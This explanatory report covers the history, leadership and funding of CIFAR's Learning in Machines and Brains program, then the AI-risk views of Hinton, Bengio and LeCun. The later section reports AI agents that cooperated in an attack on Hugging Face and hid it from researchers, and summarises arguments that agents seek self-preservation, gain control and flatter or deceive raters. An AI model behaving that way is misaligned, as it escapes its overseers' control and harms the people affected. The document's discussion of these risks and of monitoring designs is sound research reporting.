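# The leaders of CIFAR's Learning in Machines and Brains program, and their disagreement over AI risk

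## Who has led the program since 2004

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit organization in Toronto, funds long-running research programs with members from many countries and disciplines. Its Learning in Machines & Brains (LMB) program studies how brains and computers learn. It began in 2004 as Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP), led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yann LeCun of New York University later directed it together, and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind direct it now. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. They have since disagreed publicly about how dangerous the technology is.

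On the machine side, the program mainly studies neural networks, which are software made of many simple connected units. A neural network learns the strengths of its connections from data. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, each working on the output of the one before. An image-recognition network, for example, starts with pixel values and builds up more abstract features. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to follow instructions.

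In the debate over AI risk, an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

### How CIFAR runs a program

*It's only impossible until it's not*, CIFAR's fortieth-anniversary history, says that the institute opened in July 1982 and launched its first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics & Society, in 1983. For 2024–2025, CIFAR (2025) counted 502 researchers at 167 institutions in 23 countries. About a quarter of them hold chairs under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a national AI program that Canada announced in 2017. CIFAR also runs that strategy, but under a separate funding agreement, and the Learning in Machines and Brains program is much older.

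CIFAR's researchers keep their jobs at their home institutions. Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED, 2022) evaluated CIFAR and found that it pays mainly for researchers to meet, while the federal research councils pay for most of the research, including salaries and equipment. Of the 58 CIFAR program members at Canadian institutions who answered the department's survey, 51 also had funding from those councils. Three quarters of respondents (124 of 167) said the mix of disciplines was the main thing that drew them to CIFAR.

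Mann (2019) reported in *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* that each program meets twice a year, in a different place each time and often alongside a conference. CIFAR covers the travel and gives each fellow a stipend. Members present unpublished or unfinished work for people from other fields to criticize. Funding comes in five-year terms, and CIFAR renews most programs at least once; one program, on gravity, has run since 1986. CIFAR's page *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists that program's renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, so its terms have lasted from four to six years.

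A director or co-director guides a program's science. When Kording became co-director, Lerner (2022), in *Konrad Kording Appointed Co-Director the CIFAR Learning in Machines & Brains Program*, described the job as overseeing the "collective intellectual development" of more than 30 fellows, advisers and early-career scholars. Advisers counsel the program without directing it, and LMB also has an advisory committee with a chair. None of these roles is a full-time job at CIFAR, so directors and co-directors hold posts elsewhere. LeCun co-directed the program while he worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, and Lillicrap co-directs it while working at Google DeepMind.

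### The founding

Hinton joined CIFAR in 1987, 17 years before Learning in Machines and Brains began, as a fellow in an earlier program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics & Society. He was moving from the United States to the University of Toronto, and he told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that the fellowship was part of the reason he came to Canada. (The anniversary history puts him in the earlier program's first cohort, which would mean 1983, but his own account and CIFAR's other accounts give 1987.) Neural networks were out of favor for much of the next 17 years, but Hinton argued in *Scientific American* in 1992 that research on them would eventually find the learning methods that evolution had found. He spent 1998 to 2001 setting up a computational neuroscience unit at University College London, then returned to Toronto.

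The new program grew out of a meeting at the Metropolitan Hotel in Vancouver. About 15 researchers, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, made their case to Mel Silverman, who recommended to CIFAR which programs to start. They thought that a machine could learn from experience, roughly as a child does, and that building one would also teach them something about people. Most computer scientists thought that a computer needed explicit instructions and did not take the idea seriously. Silverman, a physician, had no stake in that view. He later recalled that the room went quiet whenever Hinton spoke, and that he liked how frankly the group admitted it was odd. He persuaded CIFAR to back the program.

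Hinton, Bengio and David Fleet, a computer scientist at Toronto, were among those who made the successful proposal in 2004, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). The group would draw on many disciplines to work out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, then use the findings to build machines that learn in ways similar to people. It would use vision as the test case for both aims.

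The early membership was small and, in hindsight, remarkable. Besides Bengio and LeCun, it included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, all of whom went on to senior posts in industry or to found companies. Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey, Nando de Freitas and Fleet made up much of the Canadian contingent. However, CIFAR compiled this list after the field had succeeded and had every reason to pick out the famous names.

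In 2005 the program held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 participants chosen by competition. It followed the model of an earlier school on neural networks that Hinton had led in San Diego. It still runs, now as the Deep Learning + Reinforcement Learning Summer School, and had more than 2,700 alumni by 2024, according to Sandusky.

### The succession

CIFAR gives two dates for the end of Hinton's directorship. *Geoffrey Hinton*, its biography of him, dates the directorship from 2004 to 2013. Its 2024–2025 report has him leading the program until 2014, and Sandusky likewise credits him with ten years. Google bought Hinton's start-up, DNNresearch, in 2013, and he may well have stepped back then. But CIFAR renewed the program in 2014, and Bengio and LeCun became co-directors that year, so 2014 is the better date for the formal handover.

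At about the same time, probably with the 2014 renewal or soon after it, CIFAR changed the program's name from Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception to Learning in Machines & Brains. The program had its new name by December 2015, when the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau was photographed speaking at its meeting. *Creating computers that work like the human brain*, an article from the brain research foundation Brain Canada, includes the photograph, puts the membership at 38 and names Bengio and LeCun as co-directors.

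An appendix to *Convening Great Minds* (2018), CIFAR's annual report for 2017–2018, lists all 47 people in the program. Bengio and LeCun were co-directors, and Hugo Larochelle, then at Google and the Université de Sherbrooke, was associate director. Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems chaired the advisory committee. The other advisers were Pieter Abbeel, Léon Bottou, Pietro Perona, Terrence Sejnowski, Seung and Hinton, who was also Distinguished Fellow and founding director. Kording was an associate fellow.

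LeCun gave up the directorship within the next four years. The University of Pennsylvania announced in March 2022 that Kording would become co-director on April 1, and Lerner named only Bengio as the other co-director. The two documents do not show whether Kording replaced LeCun directly or LeCun had left well before.

Bengio stepped down as a director between April 2022 and November 2024. On November 7, 2024, ELLIS (2024), a European network of AI researchers with Schölkopf as its president, reported on a meeting of the program in Toronto. It named Lillicrap and Kording as the directors, and Bengio and LeCun as advisers. The meeting was also a review of the program, which CIFAR renewed the following year. The exact dates on which Bengio left the role and Lillicrap started are unclear.

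| Period | Name | Directors | Advisers and advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2013 or 2014 | Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception | Geoffrey Hinton | Not established |
| 2014 to March 2022 at the latest | Learning in Machines & Brains (by December 2015) | Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun; Hugo Larochelle as associate director in 2017–2018 | In 2017–2018: Bernhard Schölkopf (chair), Pieter Abbeel, Léon Bottou, Geoffrey Hinton, Pietro Perona, Terrence Sejnowski, Sebastian Seung |
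| April 2022 to November 2024 at the latest | Learning in Machines & Brains | Yoshua Bengio and Konrad Kording | Not established |
| November 2024 at the latest, to 2026 | Learning in Machines & Brains | Konrad Kording and Timothy Lillicrap | In 2026: Yoshua Bengio (chair), Hugo Larochelle and Sebastian Seung (committee members), Yann LeCun and Bernhard Schölkopf (advisers) |

CIFAR's 2026 page lists Hinton as a Distinguished Fellow, so all three founders of deep learning still belong to the program, though none of them directs it. Mann noted in 2019 that each CIFAR program had at least one Canadian researcher among its leaders. LMB has kept to this pattern through every change of leadership, with Hinton in Toronto, then Bengio in Montréal, and then Lillicrap, whom CIFAR also lists under Canada.

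Sources still often describe Bengio or LeCun as co-director. The heading of CIFAR's biography, *Yoshua Bengio*, lists him as chair of the advisory committee, but the text below it describes him as co-directing the program. Brain Canada's *Learning in Machines and Brains*, a page about a project that has ended, lists both men as co-directors. CIFAR's anniversary history calls LeCun co-director in its entry for 2010, four years before he took the post. CIFAR's *Yann LeCun* correctly lists him as an adviser. Where biographies and dated lists conflict, the lists are more reliable.

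### What the program studied under each director

During Hinton's decade as leader, the program focused on vision and on learning without labels. Most practical machine learning is supervised, which means people label each example with the right answer and the system learns to reproduce those answers. In unsupervised learning, the system gets only the raw data and has to find the structure in it. Babies plainly do a good deal of this, which was one reason a group interested in brains cared about it.

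The timetable of the 2007 summer school, University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), gives a fair idea of the mix of machine learning and vision research. Hinton gave two tutorials on learning "deep generative models", networks that can produce new examples like the data they have seen, and Bengio gave one on deep architectures for "Baby AI". The other three tutors, Bruno Olshausen, Hugh Wilson and Yair Weiss, taught human and animal vision, from the perception of lightness to what happens when the two eyes see different images. The shorter talks included one on the visual cortex of macaques and another on house prices. Ilya Sutskever, who by 2018 was at OpenAI and an associate fellow of the program, spoke on modeling sequences. Andriy Mnih presented three new statistical models of language, a minor topic on the timetable.

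Many of the talks were about a technique that Hinton and his colleagues used to train deep networks one layer at a time, because training all the layers at once was hard. The first layer learned to model the raw data, without labels, and each later layer learned to model the output of the layer before it. The researchers then adjusted the whole network for a particular task. An earlier version of CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists two 2006 papers on this approach first among its selected publications, one from Hinton's group and one from Bengio's. The next entries are work on speech recognition from 2013 and a 2015 survey of deep learning in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton.

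Under Bengio and LeCun the program broadened. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and seeing which ones bring a reward, had been marginal at the 2007 school. Richard Sutton, one of its pioneers, joined as a fellow in 2015, according to CIFAR, and the summer school later added the subject to its title. The 2017–2018 list also includes Christopher Manning, who works on language, and a group of brain scientists such as James DiCarlo and Ila Fiete. In 2020 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave the program a grant for research on causality, or how a learner can tell causes from correlations. Early in 2021 CIFAR published pieces on ethics in AI research under the program's name.

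The changes of director seem to have coincided with this shift more than caused it. Deep learning was spreading into speech, language and games after 2012, and a program of its leading researchers would have followed that trend under any director. Directors can influence whom the program invites, however, and only 19 of the 47 people on the 2017–2018 membership list are on the 2026 page. Fleet, who helped propose the program, is among those who have left.

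Under Kording and Lillicrap, the program gives equal weight to brains and machines. CIFAR now describes two lines of work, one that brings ideas from neuroscience and cognitive science into machine learning, and one that uses machine learning to understand brains. The first was already in the 2004 proposal. The second gives the program a purpose that does not depend on beating industry at building AI, and it suits Kording, whose group analyzes large sets of biomedical data to learn how the brain works. A typical problem is credit assignment, which means working out which of a network's millions of connections to change, and by how much, when the network makes a mistake. Engineers have a good method for doing this in artificial networks, but researchers do not yet know how brains do it. Two members, Blake Richards and Joel Zylberberg, have also led a workshop on "neuro-foundation models",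 large networks that researchers would train on large amounts of brain data and then adapt to particular studies with relatively little new data.

The list still includes unsupervised learning, memory and reinforcement learning, but not the dangers of advanced AI. The earlier version of the page had a short passage on the social implications of AI, such as privacy, accountability and transparency, which CIFAR has since removed. CIFAR has placed AI safety research in a separate program, the Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program, which it launched in 2024–2025 with federal support. That program draws on researchers from Canada's three national AI institutes.

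## What the program cost, who paid and how much credit it is due

CIFAR has spent little on Learning in Machines and Brains: roughly $500,000 a year in the program's first decade and a little under $1 million a year between 2016 and 2021. (Amounts are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) The money's contribution to deep learning is harder to work out, partly because other funders paid for most of the members' research.

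### The first ten years

Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists three awards from CIFAR for the program: $10,000 in 2003 to develop the proposal, $2.5 million in 2004 for the first five years, and $2.5 million in 2009 for a five-year renewal. These total just over $5 million, but a January 2016 newspaper article put the cost at about $10 million over ten years.

CIFAR's support costs do not explain the gap. According to ISED, CIFAR spent 32 cents on general program support for every dollar it spent on specific programs between 2016 and 2021. Adding support costs at that rate would raise Hinton's $5 million to about $6.6 million. The newspaper figure may include money from partners, or it may be a loose recollection. Hinton's list is better evidence because it gives the year and term of each award.

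The list also shows that CIFAR was far from alone in backing neural networks. Canada's research council for science and engineering (NSERC) gave Hinton about $120,000 a year from 2002, and a federal research chair in machine learning brought him another $200,000 a year for seven years. Hinton alone was therefore getting about $320,000 a year from other federal sources, nearly two thirds of what CIFAR paid for the whole group. In 2013 Google awarded Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and two Toronto colleagues $1 million over two years, which per year matched CIFAR's spending on the program.

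### Spending from 2016 to 2021

ISED's 2022 evaluation has the best later figures. CIFAR's direct spending on the program rose from $796,000 in fiscal 2016 to $1.25 million in 2019, then fell to $743,000 in 2020 and $440,000 in 2021, a fiscal year that CIFAR had shortened to nine months. Spending on research programs as a whole fell too, and part of the drop is probably because the pandemic moved meetings online.

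CIFAR spent $5.5 million directly on the program over the six years, or $7.2 million with a proportional share of support costs. Only two other CIFAR research programs, one on consciousness and one on quantum materials, cost more. The direct spending was about 3% of the $189 million that CIFAR spent in those years, by ISED's count.

CIFAR's core activities, which include all its research programs but not the national AI strategy, cost about $21 million a year. The federal government supplied 32% of this money, the private sector 27%, the provinces 24% and partner organizations 11%. Most of the rest came from investments. ISED did not break these sources down by program. If Learning in Machines and Brains was funded in the same proportions, the federal share of its direct costs was about $1.75 million over nearly six years.

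Some partners gave money specifically for this program. In 2020 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave US$475,000 for work on causality, a large sum compared with the $743,000 that CIFAR spent on the program that fiscal year. The program had 26 fellows at the time, according to Davidson. Brain Canada describes itself as a partner of the program in *Turing Award won by 3 pioneers in artificial intelligence*, and Inria, the French national institute for computer science, has also been a partner. It is unclear how much either contributed. The program's partnership with ELLIS, which began in 2019, was scientific. Their first joint workshop, in June 2020, was about contact-tracing apps.

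### The program and the national AI strategy

The program is separate from the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, to which the federal government committed $125 million in 2017, though accounts of Canada's role in AI often conflate the two. The strategy pays for research chairs and three national institutes, and about 93% of its early funding went directly to the institutes. CIFAR kept 7% for administration, coordination and a program on AI and society.

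| Spending | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program under Hinton | 2004 to about 2014 | $5.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Program, direct costs | Fiscal 2016 to 2021 | $5.5 million | $0.95 million |
| Federal payments for the AI strategy | Four years to 2021 | $66.1 million | $16.5 million |

The first two rows leave a gap of a year or two. Assuming CIFAR spent at the 2016 rate during that gap adds at most $1.6 million, which brings its direct spending on the program to about $12 million from 2004 to 2021. The $125 million commitment was about ten times that total. The newspaper's higher figure for the first decade lowers the ratio to about seven.

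The 2021 federal budget made the two harder to separate. The $443.8 million it announced over ten years for the next phase of the strategy included $48 million for CIFAR's core activities, which include research on subjects as different as fungi and gravity.

CIFAR has a financial interest in how people tell this history. In its earlier evaluation, ISED (2017) counted $119 million in departmental funding for CIFAR since 1987. Where it mentioned the announcement of the $125 million, it also presented the program's early work on deep learning as a reason for Canada's lead in AI. Sandusky says Hinton helped advise CIFAR and the government on the strategy in 2016.

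### Money for AI safety

In 2024, the government announced funding for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. Through the institute's research program, CIFAR awards Catalyst Grants and supports Solution Networks, teams that develop tools for a practical problem. On November 19, 2025, CIFAR announced two new networks, one on synthetic evidence in the legal system and one on linguistic inequality. Both concern harms AI can already cause, rather than loss of control over AI.

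The safety program relies on the chairs and institutes that the national strategy built up, so the 2017 commitment deserves more credit for it than Learning in Machines and Brains does.

### The 2006 papers

The case for the program's scientific importance rests largely on work published in 2006. Researchers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of its connections. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the right answer and sends the error backward through the layers. One backward pass shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Slides from a talk to the University of Toronto's governing council, probably Hinton's, contrast this with changing each weight slightly in turn and measuring whether the network improved, which would be hopelessly slow.

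Backpropagation worked poorly in networks with many layers. If the weights were close to 1, the units then in common use shrank the error signal to a quarter of its size or less at each layer. After ten layers, less than a millionth of it might remain, so the early layers hardly learned.

Layer-by-layer training got around this problem. In *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets* (2006), Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained each layer as part of a simple network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. The machine has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units, which come to represent features of the data. Each unit connects to every unit of the other kind and to none of its own.

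Training starts with an example, such as an image of a handwritten digit. The image determines how likely each hidden unit is to switch on. The hidden units then produce a reconstruction of the image, and the reconstruction sets the hidden units again. For a visible unit v and a hidden unit h, the learning rule is:

change in weight = ε × (average of v × h with the data − average of v × h with the reconstruction)

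Here ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The rule strengthens a connection if its two units are on together more often with real data than with reconstructions, and weakens it if they are on together less often. The hidden units then supply the data for the next machine in the stack. This training gives the final adjustment of the whole network a much better starting point than random weights.

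On a standard test of handwritten digits, the resulting network had an error rate of 1.25%, compared with 1.4% for the best competing general-purpose method. The improvement was small, but it showed that a deep network could compete. That same year, Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used layer-by-layer training followed by backpropagation to compress images and documents into short codes. Bengio's group, which included Hugo Larochelle, later the program's associate director, showed that the approach also worked with other kinds of layer.

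Hinton's students applied the method to speech. The University of Toronto slides date the breakthrough in speech recognition to 2009, in image classification to 2012 and in machine translation, at Montréal, to 2014. The early speech networks used layer-by-layer training but the 2012 image network did not, so the link between the 2006 papers and the later boom is partly indirect. The papers led more researchers to work on deep networks, and those researchers then found simpler ways to train them.

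### What the program contributed

Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, wrote that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun "came together at CIFAR in 2004". The three shared the US$1 million award, and CIFAR naturally wanted to be associated with it. But they already knew each other by then. University of Toronto's *AM Turing Award given to Hinton* says that LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's laboratory before he went to Bell Labs, where Bengio also spent time. LeCun developed networks there that read handwriting, years before the program existed.

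Hinton made a more modest claim in a CIFAR video (2025), crediting the program with bringing together leading researchers in neural networks. Another speaker called prizewinners "the tip of the iceberg" and attributed the real advances to students, collaborators and meetings. This account is more plausible than the claim that the program invented deep learning, and the dates give it some support. Hinton lists CIFAR workshops on "energy-based" learning in December 2005 and April 2006. Restricted Boltzmann machines are energy-based models, and the papers from Toronto and Montréal came out within months of the workshops.

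However, much of the groundwork was done before the program began in 2004. Hinton had published the learning rule for restricted Boltzmann machines in 2002. His 1986 paper on backpropagation, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, came out before he joined CIFAR, while he worked in the United States with American funding. The workshops probably helped the new method spread quickly between groups, but they can hardly have produced it on their own.

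Faster chips and larger datasets mattered at least as much as the program after 2006. According to Toronto Life, neural networks pulled ahead around 2009, once computers could handle huge pools of data. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the 2012 image network on about 1.2 million labeled photographs from ImageNet, using two graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. Researchers in the United States had built ImageNet outside the program.

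CIFAR did contribute to both areas. It held a workshop in Toronto in May 2011 on using graphics chips for machine learning. It also gave its name to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small labeled images that Krizhevsky and his colleagues released in 2009 and that researchers still use to test image-recognition methods. In *Impact of the CIFAR Datasets on the development of deep learning*, Sacchetti describes how Aldo Geuna, Daniel Souza and Jeff Rodrigues assessed these datasets using interviews, surveys and statistical analysis. They concluded that the datasets had contributed significantly to deep learning. This supports giving credit to Canadian research, but it does not show that the work depended on CIFAR's meetings.

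### Schmidhuber's objections

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who long led a laboratory in Switzerland, has argued since 2015 that the three Turing laureates fail to credit earlier work. He points out that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained multilayer networks in Soviet Ukraine in 1965, and that Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematical method behind backpropagation in 1970. He also says he trained a deep stack of networks without labeled data in 1991, 15 years before the papers from Toronto and Montréal.

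Hinton replied in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He accepted that the 1986 paper had failed to cite earlier inventors, whose work he and his co-authors did not know. He does claim to have shown clearly that the method lets a network learn useful internal features, which made it popular. Schmidhuber's 1991 networks handled sequences and learned by predicting the next input. They shared the general idea of training in stages with the 2006 work, but used a different method.

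Schmidhuber is right about the older work, and his objection seriously weakens the claim, made by Brain Canada and in ISED's 2017 evaluation, that the program pioneered deep learning. The objection is weaker against the Turing Award, because making an old idea work on hard problems is also a major contribution. The C.D. Howe Institute (2025), in a text based on remarks at a conference it held with CIFAR, acknowledged that many people think Schmidhuber has had too little credit.

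His laboratory's work also suggests that deep learning would probably have succeeded without CIFAR, though perhaps later and with less of the early work in Canada. In 2010 and 2011 his group trained deep networks on graphics chips with ordinary backpropagation, skipping the layer-by-layer stage, and won contests in recognizing handwriting and traffic signs.

### What CIFAR's researchers told the government

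ISED asked people in CIFAR's research programs what would have happened to their work without CIFAR. Of 160 who answered, 38 (24%) said it would not have happened at all. On a related question, 100 of 163 (61%, though ISED gives 63%) said it might have gone ahead but would have suffered in scope, quality or timing. And 114 of 165 said belonging to CIFAR had a moderate or major influence on their ability to get other funding.

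These answers suggest that CIFAR is useful to its members, but they cannot show how much it contributed to deep learning. The survey covered 18 research programs and work done from 2016 to 2021, after the 2006 papers and the 2012 image network. Few respondents can have come from Learning in Machines and Brains. It had 47 people in 2017–2018, and CIFAR's programs had 600 members over the whole period, so its proportional share of the 160 answers would be about 12.

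The respondents also had reason to credit CIFAR generously, since it was paying them. Only 30% of the people who received the wider survey completed it, and those who valued CIFAR most may have been the most likely to reply. Even a candid researcher can only guess what would have happened if they had had the same colleagues but no CIFAR meetings.

ISED recognized some of these problems, warning in its 2017 evaluation that results are hard to attribute to CIFAR because other sponsors pay for its members' main work. In 2022 ISED did a case study of Learning in Machines and Brains, but it interviewed only managers at the three national AI institutes for its case studies. CIFAR reports that its members' work receives 3.6 times as many citations as the average in their fields, but this is weak evidence of CIFAR's effect because it chooses people who are already prominent. A fairer test would compare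 the program's early members with neural-network researchers who had similar records in 2004 and got no money from CIFAR, but ISED did not do this in either evaluation.

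## What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun each say about the danger

As late as 2021, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun agreed on how deep learning works and on what it could not yet do. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in 2023, when they concluded that AI was advancing much faster than they had expected. LeCun still thinks the danger is remote and that good engineering can prevent it.

### The 2021 joint paper

The three set out their common ground in their Turing lecture, published as Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), *Deep Learning for AI*. They began by contrasting neural networks with older AI research, which relied on hand-written rules about symbols. A symbol such as "Tuesday" had meaning only through its relations to other symbols. A neural network learns to turn each word into a vector, or list of numbers. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" get similar vectors, so what the network learns about one day largely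 carries over to the other. They suggested that people also reason mainly by quick analogies of this kind, and that step-by-step logic developed much later.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun wrote that neural networks generally work a lot better with more data and computing power, but that scaling alone would not fix some fundamental deficiencies. Machines needed many more labeled examples or trials than people do to learn a task, and they performed worse than people when conditions differed from those in training. They did best at perception and other tasks that people find effortless, while work on tasks that need deliberate steps was "still in its infancy".

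The lecture did not discuss loss of control. LeCun still sees the first of these gaps as a sign that AI needs a new approach. Hinton and Bengio were struck by how much the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 could do despite all three.

### Hinton

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. Until shortly before he left, he had believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. Alpañés (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* that Hinton now regrets his life's work to some extent.

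Hinton's change of mind came partly from research on computers that would use as little power as a brain. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he called such machines "mortal" because what each one learns depends on the quirks of its own hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. Digital networks use far more power, but the same weights work on any suitable computer. Thousands of copies can therefore train on different data and average the changes to their weights, so that each copy benefits from what all the others learned.

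Copies of a large model can share knowledge much faster than people, who have to use language. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, whereas the copies can share changes to a trillion weights. He also noted in 2023 that the largest language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet contained far more knowledge than any one person has. He suspects that backpropagation is a better learning method than whatever the brain uses.

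This is a good reason to expect digital systems to overtake people, but it does not show that they would be dangerous. Hinton's argument for the danger is about goals. An AI agent breaks a task into subgoals, much as someone traveling to Europe first has to get to an airport. Gaining control and staying switched on are subgoals that help with almost any task, because an agent can do more with more control over its surroundings and can do nothing once people switch it off. A capable agent may therefore pursue both, even though nobody gave it either goal.

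Critics often reply that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant. Hinton partly accepts this in an example that Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A moderately intelligent agent told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a much smarter one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. But Hinton thinks that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people to get things done.

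He sees a warning in a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had instructions to find a way to exploit a software flaw. Ma reported that they worked out how to cooperate and hid what they had done from the researchers.

Hinton's estimates of the risk have varied. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. That year he also said his own estimate was above 50%, but that he gave a lower number because other experts were less worried. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the 10% to 20% figure had no scientific basis. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). He said nobody would board a bus after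 hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

Constantin was describing an interview published on October 13, 2026. Eight days later, Alpañés's headline quoted Hinton as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. Hinton may have had a shorter period or a narrower outcome in mind. In November he said in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, which fits the higher figure better. He has never published a calculation behind his numbers, so they are best read as rough statements of concern.

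In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed building AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. He argued that people could not keep a much smarter system submissive, because it would find ways around their controls. But a baby has considerable control over its mother because of her evolved instincts, and he knew of no other case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. A superintelligence with similar instincts would have a reason to keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, because it would not want people to come to harm.

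Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such a system, so the proposal is more of a research goal than a method. He made the same point in September 2026, saying that people may be safer with a more intelligent AI if its main concern is their well-being, but that the main concern of today's systems is whatever goal they are given. He told Kennedy that far too little effort was going into working out how people could share the planet with a superintelligence. He also wants to slow AI development.

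### Bengio

In an open letter to AI researchers, *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026), Bengio wrote that for years before 2023 he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, convinced him that AI was much further along than he had assumed and that nobody knew how to control it. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI might be only a few years or a couple of decades away. He had previously thought it would take decades or even centuries.

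This account explains why he changed his mind, but his case for the danger rests on how companies train their models. He made this case in a blog post on September 11, 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Models first learn to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People wrote it while pursuing their own goals, and survival and control are common themes in it, so a model can pick up the same patterns.

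Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for reasoning its way to correct answers, completing tasks with software tools and behaving in ways that human raters approve of. After training, the model keeps acting as if it were still being rewarded. But approval is a vague target, because raters can be flattered or deceived. Many users have seen a mild result of this in chatbots that tell them what they want to hear. A larger model with more training is better at finding actions that score well, including ones its developers never intended.

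Like Hinton, Bengio argues that staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal. He adds that agents whose goals overlap have a reason to communicate and cooperate, which would help explain the coordinated attack on Hugging Face. He calls these ideas hypotheses, and he uses words such as "seek" as shorthand for how a trained system behaves, without implying that it is conscious. If he is right, misbehavior could get worse as models improve, unless developers train them differently.

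Bengio considers intelligence dangerous when it comes with goals, especially self-preservation, and the ability to act on them. In the Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that the extreme outcome could be the destruction of humanity, and that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious.

Bengio's proposed solution is to build AI that is intelligent but has no goals. Bengio, Michael Cohen, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues described such a system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would combine a world model that proposes theories to explain the data with an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions.

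The world model would first generate many possible theories and assign each a probability, which would be higher for theories that are simple and fit the data well. The data would include what people have written, but the system would treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming it is true. A chatbot trained to imitate people has no built-in separation between facts and common opinions.

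The inference system would then answer a question by averaging over the theories:

P(answer given the data) = sum over all theories of P(answer given the theory) × P(theory given the data)

Suppose the question is whether a new chemical is poisonous. One theory has a 90% probability of being right and implies a 1% chance of poisoning, while a rival theory has a 10% probability and implies a 60% chance. The overall chance of poisoning is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%. A system that used only the leading theory would estimate 1% and miss most of the risk. There are far too many theories to add up one by one, so the plan is to train neural networks to approximate the sum.

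Developers would train Scientist AI to give accurate probabilities, and would not reward it for what happens in the world after it answers. Training would therefore not encourage it to slant its answers to influence people or keep itself running. Scientists could use it to suggest explanations and experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was above a limit people had set.

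A clear weakness of the design is that somebody could turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal. The 2025 paper acknowledges that technical design alone cannot prevent this kind of misuse. It is also unclear whether a system without goals could understand a highly capable agent well enough to judge its actions.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, to build the system. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* By July 2026 it had a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for using a non-agentic AI to judge and block other models, Digital Journal reported in *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). In September the governments of Canada and Germany gave LawZero C$300 million, about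 25 times what CIFAR spent directly on Learning in Machines and Brains from 2004 to 2021.

In the October letter, Bengio said he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control, though he thought LawZero lacked time and people. He urged staff at the leading companies to leave if they truly put safety first, because their safety work was not slowing the race enough. In November, he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

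### LeCun

LeCun thinks superintelligence is not close, mainly because he expects large language models to fall short of human-level intelligence. In July 2026, he said that these models handle sequences of symbols well and can pass exams, but do not understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reported LeCun's claim that a child learns more by watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

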